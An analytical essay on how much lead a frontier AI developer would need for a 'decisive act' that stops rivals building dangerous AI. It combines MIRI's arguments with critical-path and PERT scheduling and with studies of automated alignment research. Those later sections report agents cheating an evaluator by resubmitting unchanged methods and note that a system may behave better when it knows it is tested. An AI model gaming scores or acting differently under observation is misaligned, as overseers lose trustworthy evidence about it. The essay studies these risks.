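# How much lead a decisive AI act would need, and how large frontier AI leads are

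## What a lead is and what it would have to cover

A decisive act is one actor's use of AI to stop its rivals from building dangerous AI. Some AI strategists have proposed that the first developer to build a very capable system should carry out such an act, because they expect less careful developers to follow with systems that nobody can control. After building the system, the developer would still have a good deal of work to do to stop everyone else, and it would have to finish that work within its lead.

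The idea of a decisive AI act comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, who called it a "pivotal act". Arbital's *Pivotal act*, the reference entry for the term, defines it as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The bar is deliberately high because people can nearly always argue that a favourite project is somehow relevant. Curing cancer or proving the Riemann Hypothesis would not qualify, because AI research would carry on much as before. The entry compares that research to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, some good and some fatal. A card that slows the dealing by one per cent would hardly matter, but a joker that keeps every ace from coming up would matter enormously. The term took a while to spread. The forum post *“Pivotal Acts”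 means something specific* gives a first-hand recollection of hearing it discussed only from 2020, and suggests that most people probably picked it up from context without reading the definition.

Decisive acts are a narrower category than pivotal acts. One of Arbital's examples of a pivotal act is an AI that uploads fifty human researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, so that they have time to work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their builders intend). That would not by itself stop anyone from building a hostile superintelligence. The same entry also describes a limited AI that prevents hostile superintelligences from arising, perhaps only for a time, and this is the act that needs the kind of lead considered here.

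MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future to the need for a decisive act. Humanity would first need a stable period in which to work out what it wants. Before that, somebody would have to end the "acute risk period", the years when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) threatens an existential catastrophe and everyone has to decide in haste. MIRI thought the most likely way to end it was to have an AGI carry out a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks. The project in charge would need a large enough lead to spend substantial time on safety. MIRI did not put a number on that lead.

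In the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, published on the web by MIRI, Yudkowsky wrote that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five other actors will be able to. Elsewhere in the essay, the next developer arrives after six months, a year, or three years. He derives none of these figures, and his argument does not need an exact one. He argues that the others will still build AGI if the leader holds back or builds only something weak and safe. So while few actors have AGI, one of them must use it to do something big enough to prevent the rest from building an unaligned one. He adds that there is no "pivotal weak act", meaning one that is safe because the AI is feeble, yet strong enough to stop the next project. People who prefer gradual processes across many institutions reject the premise, but the claim matters for timing because it implies that the act requires an AI so capable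 that it needs serious alignment work before anyone dares to use it.

### The five stages

The work divides into five stages.

1. Align: the developer gets the system to pursue the task its operators set, without harmful aims or side effects.
2. Verify: the developer gathers enough evidence of that alignment to trust the system with the act.
3. Build: the developer produces whatever the act needs, whether software, trained staff, factories or machines.
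4. Execute: the developer carries out the act.
5. Enforce: the developer, or a body to which it hands the job, detects and stops new attempts to build dangerous AI.

MIRI's account includes the first three. MIRI asks for a "minimal" aligned AGI, because every capability beyond the minimum makes alignment harder. It also asks developers to state and check every basic assumption behind their case for safety, and it expects engineering work after that.

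Execution must be followed by enforcement, because a one-time interruption only postpones the deadline. As chips get cheaper and knowledge spreads, weaker and weaker actors come within reach of AGI. Yudkowsky gives the same reason for thinking that voluntary restraint among the big actors would only delay AGI. Enforcement need not look like conquest. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) suggests in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a project with an aligned AI might help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized AGI projects instead of taking over the world.

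Discussions of AI competition often skip the build and execute stages, which lie between having a better model and having its effects in the world. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, argues that a 2026 policy paper by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, does this by assuming that transformative capabilities will diffuse almost immediately.

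### Two clocks

The threshold is the lowest level of AI capability at which its holder could carry out a decisive act, given enough time. When the leader crosses the threshold, its system may still be unaligned, and it may have none of the equipment the act requires.

Two clocks start on that day. The first measures the required lead, and it stops at the enforcement start, the moment at which rivals can no longer reach the threshold undetected and unhindered. The second measures the available lead, and it stops when the nearest unrestrained rival reaches the threshold. Write *L* for the date on which the leader crosses, *E* for the enforcement start and *R* for the date on which the rival crosses. Then:

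- required lead = *E* − *L*
- available lead = *R* − *L*
- the act is in time if *E* − *L* < *R* − *L*

The first clock stops when enforcement starts, because the rival is no longer catching up from then on, even though enforcement has to last for years. The second stops when the rival crosses the threshold. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* argues that a system able to perform the act could also kill everybody, and that only its design keeps it from doing so. A rival that crosses the threshold therefore has a dangerous system whether or not it wants to perform an act of its own. A careless rival would also skip the first two stages, so the leader can't count on extra time while the rival does its safety work.

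The date *L* appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels, which leaves *E* < *R*. A leader therefore gains no extra time by slowing down shortly before the threshold. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* assumes that a responsible company is in the lead and is willing to slow down for several months. A three-month pause before the threshold shortens the available lead by three months. If the developer uses the pause for alignment work that it would otherwise have done afterwards, the required lead also shrinks by three months, and the result of the test doesn't change. There may still be excellent safety reasons for pausing on one side of the threshold rather than the other.

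Neither the required lead nor the available lead is known in advance, and comparing their averages can mislead. In a hypothetical case, the required lead is equally likely to be four or twelve months, and the available lead is independently equally likely to be six or fourteen. The leader has two months to spare on average, but it has a one-in-four chance of failing because it needs twelve months and has only six.

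Work that the developer finishes before the threshold does not count against the lead, because the lead is measured from the threshold. If a plant takes eighteen months to build and construction begins two years before the threshold, the plant adds nothing to the required lead. If construction begins one year before, six months of it remain. The same holds for inspection agreements, test methods and staff training. MIRI put great weight on choosing early on AI designs that people can understand, since it expected most designs to be hard to align afterward without "long, multi-year delays".

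But preparation can draw researchers and computing power away from the race to the threshold, so that *L* slips while *R* stays the same. Some preparation is also impossible without the finished system. Yudkowsky expects about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence to appear only at late stages of capability, so they can't be studied beforehand unless someone foresees them and provokes them early.

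*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts strategies by how much lead time they leave for safety work. Plan A assumes strong international cooperation and has ten years. Plan B has one to three years, which the US government secures. In Plan C, a leading company has only its own lead of two to nine months. In these plans, the lead time is for making AI safe, which corresponds to aligning and verifying. A decisive act would also have to fit building, execution and the start of enforcement into the same lead.

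### Which rival counts

The available lead lasts until the first rival reaches the threshold, so the leader's average distance from the field is irrelevant. That rival may not be the runner-up in a ranking of models, because some rivals are restrained. A rival is restrained if something reliable keeps it short of the threshold, such as a pause that inspectors verify, a government that would step in, or a merger with the leader's own project. If the second-placed developer is restrained and the third is not, the available lead is measured to the third.

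A rival counts as restrained only if others can verify its restraint. A Fudan University account of a proposed pause among frontier laboratories gives the usual reasoning that a laboratory halting alone falls behind its competitors and achieves little for safety. The proposal therefore requires laboratories in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop under the same conditions and with effective verification. If a government can order its own companies to halt, domestic competitors drop out of the count and the deadline depends on the nearest foreign developer. Without such an order, the deadline may depend on another company in the same city.

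Lagging rivals might also pool their work and arrive sooner than any of them would alone. Kokotajlo doubts that this is easy, because AI progress depends heavily on rare individuals talking face to face, but laboratories could pool computing power without much conversation. He also notes, correctly, that a successful coalition is in effect just another project, so the test can count it as the nearest rival. Theft is worse still for the leader, because a rival that steals the threshold system itself reaches the threshold that day. This is one reason MIRI listed strong operational security among the things an adequate project must have.

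### Months, points and computing power

People use the word "lead" for at least three quantities. In an invented example, two developers run their models on the same set of tests, and each model gets a single score, much as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The leader reached 100 points in January and has 110 in July, when the rival reaches 100. The leader also has four times the rival's computing power. Its lead could therefore be given as six months, 10 points, or a factor of four in computing power.

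The leader is ten points ahead. The rival has just reached the score that the leader had in January, so the time lag is six months. The leader also has four times as much computing power, and if the rival doubles its stock every year, it will need two years to own what the leader owns today. These numbers are consistent because they measure different things. Only a lead measured in months can be used in the test, because factories, inspections and negotiations all take calendar time.

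Turning the other two into months requires an assumption about speed. Suppose the threshold is 110 and the leader has just crossed it. If the rival climbs at 20 points a year, as the leader did, it arrives in six months and the available lead equals the measured lag. At 10 points a year it needs twelve months, and at 40 only three. The time lag is how long the rival took to repeat an old achievement, while the available lead is how long it will take to reach the threshold after the leader does, so the two agree only if the pace holds.

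Computing power is an even less direct measure of a lead. In its paper, Anthropic calls it the most important ingredient for frontier models and says that democracies hold a substantial lead in it. That may well be so, but a lead in computing power doesn't establish how far ahead a developer is in time. A developer with a quarter of the chips can be six months behind, or two years, depending on how well it uses them and how much it can learn from what others publish.

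A lead in ideas is easy to confuse with a lead in clock time, as Kokotajlo's work shows. In 2019 he argued that a thirty-year lead during the Industrial Revolution would have let one power take over the world, so a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough if progress were 10 to 100 times faster. He later withdrew part of the argument in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, enough superiority to take over the world), because he had treated a lead in hoarded ideas as a lead in clock time. If two identical cars accelerate up a ramp three seconds apart, the distance between them grows but the time gap stays the same. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, as public research pushes every laboratory, the distance still grows a little but the time gap shrinks sharply. A leading laboratory can therefore gain points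 on its rivals while its lead in time shrinks.

Kokotajlo's range of 0.3 to 3 years is an estimate, taken from military history, of how far ahead one must be to prevail. It is not a sum of the time that aligning, building or enforcing would take. In the discussion under the review, a reader asked whether the ability to prevail depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo answered "maybe". Both can matter, because the lead in time determines whether the work is finished before the rival catches up, and the gap in capability affects whether the rival can resist in the meantime.

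### Blocking takes less than copying

A rival may be able to interfere with the plan before it reaches the threshold, and the available lead doesn't account for this. The rival needs a system as capable as the leader's to copy the act, but it may be able to frustrate the act just by noticing what is happening and hiding its computing centres, protecting them, or making it politically harder for the leader to continue. In the invented example, suppose that a rival at 105 points could do enough of this to make the act fail. Climbing at 20 points a year, the rival reaches 105 in three months. The available lead is still six months, but the usable lead is three, and the act and the start of enforcement both have to fit within it.

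A rival that is able to block the leader still has to find out in time. Yudkowsky assumes that it would, remarking that a developer does not get a thousand failed attempts "because people will notice". Kokotajlo is somewhat more hopeful for the leader. He expects leaks and spying to become only a little more frequent even if technology moves 10 to 100 times faster, because the people and institutions will be much the same, though he says he isn't particularly confident. Secrecy would be hardest to keep during the building stage, because a large construction programme is harder to hide than a training run.

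How much of the lead disappears in this way depends on the act. Governments that have agreed to an inspection regime have little reason to obstruct it, so for an act of that kind the usable lead may be close to the full available lead. But a major state that would resist an act by every means it has can draw on its intelligence services and nuclear deterrent before its AI laboratories catch up. The usable lead against such a state could be zero on the day the leader crosses the threshold, however far behind the state's best model is.

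## How a critical path is calculated

The required lead is shorter than the sum of the five stages' lengths, because some of the work can run at the same time. Engineers have used the critical path method to calculate such figures since the late 1950s. A planner lists the tasks in a project, estimates how long each will take, and notes which tasks have to wait for which others. The minimum time for the project is the total time taken by the longest chain of tasks that must be done in order.

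### Chemical plants and submarine missiles

The method began at the chemical company DuPont in December 1956, as Kelley, Walker and Sayer (1989) recall in *The origins of CPM*. DuPont wanted to know whether computers could schedule its engineering projects, and Remington Rand, which made the UNIVAC computer, assigned James Kelley to help. He worked with DuPont's Morgan Walker. *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) separates deciding which tasks a project needs, and in what order, from putting dates on them. Planners usually did both together.

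They first tried the method on the construction of a $10 million chemical plant, which they divided into 393 jobs. Only about a tenth of the jobs were critical, meaning that a delay to the job would delay the whole plant by the same amount. Of 156 deliveries, seven were critical, and DuPont's ordinary schedulers had missed three of them. By speeding up only the critical jobs, DuPont could have finished four months early for about 1 per cent more in direct cost. DuPont didn't run the project on the new schedule, but it did use the method for maintenance shutdowns at its Louisville works, where by the inventors' account the average shutdown fell from 125 hours to 93.

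The US Navy developed a similar technique for Polaris, a submarine-launched missile project that involved about 3,000 contractors and agencies. The Navy Special Projects Office's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958) sets out the technique, which became known as PERT. According to Weaver (2014), PERT came six to twelve months after DuPont's method, but the PERT team invented the term "critical path". DuPont had built chemical plants before and could estimate most jobs from experience. The Navy was scheduling research, so it built uncertainty into the calculation.

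### A worked example

Suppose a charity wants to open a small clinic in a rented building. It has to draw up plans, refit the building, get a scanner delivered, recruit staff, train them, and finally install the scanner and test everything. The refit and the scanner order can't start until the plans are done. Training has to wait for recruitment. Installation needs the refitted building, the scanner and the trained staff.

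| Task | Months | Waits for | Earliest start | Earliest finish | Latest start | Latest finish | Float |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | 2 | nothing | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Refit | 5 | plans | 2 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Scanner delivery | 4 | plans | 2 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Recruitment | 3 | nothing | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Training | 2 | recruitment | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Installation and test | 2 | refit, scanner, training | 7 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 |

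The planner first works forward from the start. The plans take up the first two months, so the refit runs from month 2 to month 7 and the scanner arrives at month 6. The staff finish their training at month 5. Installation can't start until all three are done, at month 7, and the clinic opens at month 9. The six tasks add up to 18 months of work but take only nine calendar months.

Then the planner works backward from month 9 to find how late each task could start without delaying the opening. Installation has to start by month 7, so the scanner has to arrive by then. Delivery takes four months, which means that the charity can order the scanner as late as month 3. It could have ordered at month 2, so this task has one month of float. The rules for every task are:

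- earliest start = the largest earliest finish among the tasks it waits for (0 if it waits for none)
- earliest finish = earliest start + duration
- latest finish = the smallest latest start among the tasks that wait for it (the end of the project if none do)
- latest start = latest finish − duration
- float = latest start − earliest start

Plans, refit and installation have no float. They form the critical path, and their durations add up to nine months.

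Consecutive tasks can share the same float. Recruitment and training each have two months of float in the table, but these are the same two months, so if recruitment finishes two months late, training has none left. Kelley and Walker therefore distinguish the total float shown here from free float, which is how far a task can slip without delaying the earliest start of any later task. Training has two months of free float and recruitment has none. The free-float method can still underestimate the probability that delays will spread from task to task. Miller (2024) cites an evaluation by Ellinas and colleagues that found this in a multi-billion-dollar infrastructure project with more than 65,000 tasks.

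### Speeding up the right task

Suppose the charity pays extra to have the scanner delivered in two months instead of four. The clinic still opens at month 9, because the building isn't ready any sooner. If the charity instead keeps the four-month delivery and cuts the refit from five months to four, the clinic opens at month 8. Cutting the refit to three months doesn't make the opening any earlier, because the building is then ready at month 5 but the scanner doesn't arrive until month 6. The critical path now runs through the scanner, and the refit has a month of float.

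To open at month 7, the charity has to cut both the refit and the delivery to three months. Recruitment and training then have no float either, so all six tasks are critical and a delay to any of them delays the opening. In 1959, E. I. Pina of Boeing asked Walker about one critical path replacing another. Walker answered that compressing a schedule adds critical paths and that the old one doesn't drop out entirely. This is right as long as the planner stops shortening a task once it no longer helps. A heavily compressed schedule therefore has little float anywhere.

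There is also a limit to how far money can shorten a task. Ten workers can't do a task twice as fast as five if there is only room for five. Concrete takes time to set, and even if a builder buys a quick-setting kind, that takes time too. Kelley and Walker call the shortest possible time for a task its crash duration. The crash durations along the critical path add up to the project's serial time.

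The basic calculation also assumes there are enough people to do all the tasks that could run at once. In one of DuPont's projects, the schedule required 27 mechanics when only 8 were available, and fitting the work to 8 lengthened the critical path by about 20 per cent. An AI developer would have the same problem if two stages that could otherwise run in parallel needed the same few researchers.

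### Three estimates for each task

The Navy team had little experience of similar projects to go on, so it asked the engineers for three durations for each task. They gave an optimistic one (*a*), the most likely one (*m*) and a pessimistic one (*b*), which perhaps one similar task in a hundred would need. PERT turns these into an average and a measure of spread:

- mean = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6
- standard deviation = (*b* − *a*) / 6

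If the clinic's refit will most likely take five months but could take anything from four to twelve, its mean is (4 + 20 + 12) / 6 = 6 months, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 months. A schedule that uses the most likely figure would be a month too short on average. The estimates the Navy team collected were often skewed the same way, with the likely time closer to the optimistic one than to the pessimistic one.

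The team derived the formula by assuming that a task's duration follows a beta distribution, which here means a curve with a single peak at *m* and fixed ends at *a* and *b*. It chose this distribution by intuition because it had no data. It set the standard deviation at a sixth of the range, a common rule of thumb. Finding the exact mean would then have required solving a cubic equation for every task, so the team used a linear approximation, which puts the mean a third of the way from *m* to the midpoint between *a* and *b*. The team expected to reconsider the formula's weights once it could compare estimates with results.

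The mean duration of a chain is the sum of the mean durations of its tasks. If the task durations vary independently, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) also add up. The total duration of a long chain roughly follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve, so a planner can estimate the probability of finishing by any date. In the Navy's sample network, the expected finish was week 92 with a standard deviation of about six weeks, so the probability of finishing by the scheduled date, week 82, was 5 per cent.

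### Waiting for several tasks at once

If a project's next step depends on several parallel tasks, it can start only when the slowest is done. If two independent tasks each have a 50 per cent chance of finishing by month 10, the chance that both do is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent. With five such tasks, it is about 3 per cent. For an even chance that all five finish by month 10, each would need an 87 per cent chance.

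PERT's calculation misses this delay because at each junction it keeps only the chain with the longest mean. The Navy team knew this, and its report gives the example of two parallel tasks that each take 12 months on average, with a standard deviation of one month. Both are done after about 12.5 months on average, but PERT gives 12. With five such tasks, the average would be about 13.2 months. The team guessed that the error in its own results might be a couple of months, and it kept the simplification partly because a single critical path is useful to managers. Kelley and Walker objected that PERT makes every calculated date too early, and proposed using the full range of probabilities for each task instead.

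Auditors still warn about this effect, which they call merge bias. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, from the US Government Accountability Office, describes a Coast Guard ship whose key delivery milestone had 57 tasks leading directly into it and was already five days behind. Even if 57 independent tasks each had a 99 per cent chance of being on time, there would be only a 56 per cent chance that all of them were on time. The shipbuilder hadn't analysed the schedule risk, because the contract didn't require it.

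Real tasks are seldom independent, which can reduce the effect. The clinic's refit and scanner delivery both depend on the plans, so late plans are likely to delay both. If five tasks always ran late or on time together, waiting for all five would be no worse than waiting for one. Float also helps, because the scanner can arrive a few weeks late without delaying anything else. GAO recommends estimating the combined effect with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random duration for each task, calculates the finish date, and repeats this many times to find how often the project meets its deadline.

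The start of enforcement could easily be a meeting point of this kind, because it might need working equipment, trained staff and legal authority all at once. Preparing these in parallel would still be much faster than preparing them one after another, but the time for all three has to be longer than the average time for the slowest one.

### How late large projects finish

All of these calculations depend on people's estimates, and people estimate large projects badly. Dan Gardner, who wrote *How Big Things Get Done* with Bent Flyvbjerg, told Mind Tools (2023) that in a database of more than 16,000 projects, a little under half came in on budget and about 8.5 per cent were both on budget and on time. Only half a per cent also delivered the benefits they had promised, according to Gardner and Flyvbjerg's summary for the Next Big Idea Club. The share that finished on time may be a good deal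 higher than 8.5 per cent, because that figure excludes projects that were on time but over budget.

The size of the delays matters more for a lead than how common they are. Benjamin Sovacool and Hanee Ryu of Boston University compiled data on 662 energy projects in 83 countries, built between 1936 and 2024. Hurley reports for the university that the average project took almost two years longer than planned. Nuclear plants had the most extreme delays, while solar farms and transmission lines often finished early or under budget. Power Magazine reports that the average project in the same study went 40.6 per cent over budget but total spending was 66 per cent over, so the more expensive projects tended to overrun by a larger percentage.

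*Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) found that a fifth of the past nuclear projects it analysed took more than twice as long as planned. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) cites earlier research in which the ratio of actual to estimated time followed a lognormal curve rather than a normal one. On a lognormal curve, a project is as likely to take at least twice the median time as it is to take half of it or less. If the median is 12 months, a project is as likely to run at least 12 months over it as to finish at least six months under it.

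PERT allows for much less bad luck than this. Its curve ends at the pessimistic estimate, and the Navy team told engineers to leave "acts of God", such as wrecks and unusual strikes, out of that estimate. The overrun figures don't carry over directly to an AI developer, which might spend money to save time where a power company wouldn't. Still, a developer that expects a construction stage to take 12 months should take seriously the possibility that it will take 24.

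### Steps that nobody has listed

Pich, Loch and De Meyer point out in *On Uncertainty, Ambiguity, and Complexity in Project Management* that the critical path method and PERT both take the tasks and their order as given. PERT lets a task's duration vary, but the planner still has to know that the task exists. Adding spare time to the schedule helps with known uncertainties, but the planner can't calculate how much to add for a step nobody has foreseen, because there is no mean or variance to work from.

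The method therefore works best on familiar projects. Pich and colleagues give the example of a cruise ship under construction at St. Nazaire, which involved hundreds of subcontractors but almost no risk of a major surprise. DuPont's shutdowns were similar. Engineers never knew exactly what they would find when they opened a reactor, but most jobs were the same every time, and the float in the other jobs was usually enough to absorb the extra work. Nobody has aligned a system capable of a decisive act, so a developer has no list of usual jobs to start from.

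Research also tends to return to earlier tasks, but a critical path diagram can't contain a loop, because a task can't come before itself. The Navy team dealt with this by treating all the tasks in a loop as one task. That makes the calculation possible, but the planner then has to guess how many rounds the combined task will take. Aligning and verifying an AI system may well form such a loop, since a failed test sends the developer back to alignment. GERT, a simulation technique from 1966, allows tasks to repeat, but the planner has to know in advance which ones might and how likely that is.

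Pich and colleagues recommend two ways to handle steps that nobody can foresee. One is to plan only the next few tasks in detail and replan when the results contradict the team's assumptions. The other is to try several solutions in parallel and keep the best, as the Manhattan Project did with rival designs. Replanning takes time, and parallel attempts need more people and equipment than a single attempt.

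## Time to align and verify the system

In 2017 Yudkowsky proposed a minimum for the time alignment adds to an AI project. He compared two projects with the same ideas for making AI capable and similar amounts of computing power. One cuts every corner it can and builds an unaligned superintelligence. The other hurries where possible but takes enough care to keep its chance of success above 25 per cent. He argued that in the ordinary case the careful project needs at least 50 per cent more serial time or two more years, whichever is less.

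If the reckless project takes *T* months, this gives:

- extra time for the careful project ≥ the smaller of *T*/2 and 24 months

A 12-month project therefore grows by at least six months and a 30-month project by at least 15. The two-year cap applies to projects of 48 months or longer, so even a ten-year project grows by only two years. The careful developer needs a head start equal to this extra time just to have an aligned system ready when its rival has a dangerous one.

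Yudkowsky's evidence comes from engineering projects in which failure has serious consequences. Engineers check a space probe far more thoroughly than a machine they can repair, because they can't fix the probe after launch. NASA wrote almost bug-free code for some projects, at about 100 times the usual cost per line. Surgeons would work faster if they were operating on large plants and it were acceptable to kill one in ten. The extra time goes into additional components, longer chains of approval, deeper testing, and replacing quick fixes that a careless team would have kept.

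He expected an AI project to need similar extra time. People would have to approve the system's major decisions, which would limit how fast it could work. The team might build a second AI to inspect the first. It would also have to stop to investigate surprises that a careless team would patch and forget. Since nobody would know in advance which part would come closest to failing, the team would have to strengthen all of them.

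These comparisons are better evidence that precautions add time than of how much time they add. Several measure money or effort, not time, and a team that spends 100 times as much per line of code may have more reviewers working at once. None compares how long the same product took with and without the precautions. Yudkowsky offered 50 per cent as a modest working premise, and he was puzzled that people who accepted the rest of his argument disputed it.

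Under the rule, the extra time also depends on how fast the reckless project is. If AI assistance cut that project to four months, the minimum extra time would fall to two months, although safety tests might not shorten in proportion. A commercial rival can't skip alignment altogether, because customers want a model that does what they ask, so the difference between the two projects may be smaller than Yudkowsky supposed. The 25 per cent condition is also lenient, since a developer could meet it and still fail three times out of four, and better odds would presumably take longer.

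### Research that more people cannot speed up

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, has a toy model of why a larger staff might not help. In it, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish that part in five years. Soares thinks 1,800 people over ten years would be more realistic, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 fall into four chunks of 25 person-years each, and nobody can finish a chunk in less than 25 years.

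In this model, 40 people could do all the work in 25 years, with four on the long chunks and 36 on the rest. Forty thousand people would also need 25 years. In critical path terms, the long chunks have no float, while the short pieces have up to 20 years. If AGI is 26 years away and a discovery brings it two years closer, alignment would be finished a year too late, even if the same discovery completed all 900 years of the parallel work.

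Soares made up the numbers to illustrate a distinction between two kinds of research. A large group can divide up the work of observing how existing AI systems behave. But ten researchers can't find the right concepts for thinking about minds in a tenth of the time it would take one. He compares this work to finding general relativity, which he thinks required someone to withdraw for years and rebuild the basic ideas. In the worst case, a field has to train a new generation on a half-right theory before anyone sees what is wrong with it.

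Some readers objected that his examples come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, whereas engineering goes much faster when a country assigns many more people to it in wartime. The reply was that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle. Another objection is that the theory may be unnecessary, because if practical methods are good enough for one generation of AI, that generation might help develop the methods for the next.

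This disagreement matters more for the required lead than any other question about alignment. If even one 25-year chunk of work is unfinished when the leader crosses the threshold, no plausible lead is long enough for people to finish it. A decisive act is feasible only if researchers have finished that work beforehand, AI can do it much faster than people, or the work is unnecessary.

### Discoveries that force a redesign

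Soares also listed some more immediate problems in July 2017, in notes he later published as *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*. He imagined a team that had rushed to build a general learning system and could, if reckless, have it improving itself within a year. Each of the 17 problems he listed might force the team to stop and redesign or retrain large parts of the system.

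Many of the entries are about safety features that the system's design can't accommodate. The programmers want an alarm for certain kinds of thought, but those thoughts arise from many parts of the system at once and no tool can read them. When they try to keep the system from reasoning about geopolitics, it stops working, because another part had been using geopolitical puzzles to manage an internal resource. They also want to give it a new goal, but they can only do so with a huge number of training examples, and there are none of a machine that nobody has built.

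Other problems appear late. The system may turn out to be easy to trick or blackmail, which matters if the act exposes it to hostile people. Soares expects that making it resistant would take many months. The team may also realize that its planned act requires something unsafe, such as detailed modelling of human psychology. It would then have to choose a different act and redesign the system for it.

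The most exact duration Soares gives is "many months", and he warns that the list is narrow and reflects what came to mind on one day. He thinks the more basic danger is that the team will discover its system wants to kill people and won't know how to change that. A note introducing the list calls for a safety-conscious group with more than a year of lead.

If a team runs into three of the 17 problems and each takes three months to fix, it loses three months if it can fix them all at once, or nine if it has to fix them one at a time. Nine seems more likely, because in many of Soares's stories a change to one part of the system breaks another.

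### What automated researchers have managed

Neither man could study automated researchers in 2017, but by 2026 some existed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and sent the result to a separate evaluator. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours and shared their results.

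A method's score was the fraction of the possible improvement it achieved. If the original model scores 0.4 on a test and a perfect model would score 1, a trained model that scores 0.7 has achieved half of the possible improvement. The researchers took the geometric mean over three to five tests, so a method scored zero overall if at least one test showed no improvement.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures, and the gains carried over to tests the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also collected proposals from 28 people, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best automated method overtook the best human one after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure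 is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

A second experiment is closer to a leading developer's task. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data and raised the model's score on an automated audit of its behaviour to 65 per cent. The version Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72 per cent.

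If aligning a threshold system were all work of this kind, it might take weeks, and Yudkowsky's minimum would be too high for any project longer than a few months. But the agents could only improve what someone already knew how to measure, and Chen and colleagues point out that a new or rare failure has no benchmark. They didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also note that some failures may appear only when a model works by itself for days, in which case each experiment takes far longer than 30 minutes.

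The agents also tried few new approaches. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods used the same basic technique, which was already prominent in the literature. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. The cheating didn't affect the reported results, but the agents made little effort to hide it.

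Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research with no fixed score. They gave an Opus 4.8 agent the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and rented chips. It did all the engineering the research required, but the original papers' authors graded its work and rejected both of the agent's papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

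The agents gave up on their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticized the research design, the agents kept it and added caveats to their claims. They had time and money to start again, since the six days included a 24-hour extension and both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, failed in much the same way on one of the two questions.

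One of these mistakes would be especially dangerous in safety work. An agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". A developer would make the same leap if it concluded that its system had no hidden goals because a few tests found none.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. Models released since then may do better. Still, the two studies suggest that AI can already speed up much of the work in Soares's 900 person-years. Neither shows AI shortening the other 100, which depend on somebody noticing that the whole approach is wrong.

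### Why verification is a gate

The act has to wait until the system passes verification. The developer can build equipment in the meantime, at the risk of wasting it. But it can't try out the act with a system it doesn't trust, because nobody could undo the result.

Some of the testing needs computing power more than calendar time. To be 95 per cent confident that a system misbehaves in fewer than one run in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. (A system that misbehaved in exactly one run in 1,000 would get through all 3,000 with a probability of 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.) With enough chips, the developer can do all the runs on the same day. The reliability of the result depends on the quality of the tests, and a capable system may behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested.

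If the act requires the system to work for a month with little supervision, a realistic test takes a month, however many copies the developer runs at once. A simulation might go faster, but not when the system has to deal with real people or machines. Human judgement also takes time. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers partly because expert reviewers needed days to grade each one, and the evidence about a threshold system would be much harder to assess than a conference paper.

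After a failed test, the team has to find the cause, retrain the system, and then repeat the tests it had already passed, because fixing one alignment failure can make another worse. Suppose that each round of verification takes *v* months, each repair takes *r* months, and the system has the same probability *p* of passing every time. The average number of failures before it passes is (1 − *p*)/*p*, so:

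- average time from the first test to a pass = *v* + (*r* + *v*)(1 − *p*)/*p*

If each verification takes two months, each repair takes one, and the system has a 50 per cent chance of passing each time, the process takes five months on average. There is a one-in-four chance that the system fails at least twice, in which case the process takes eight months or more.

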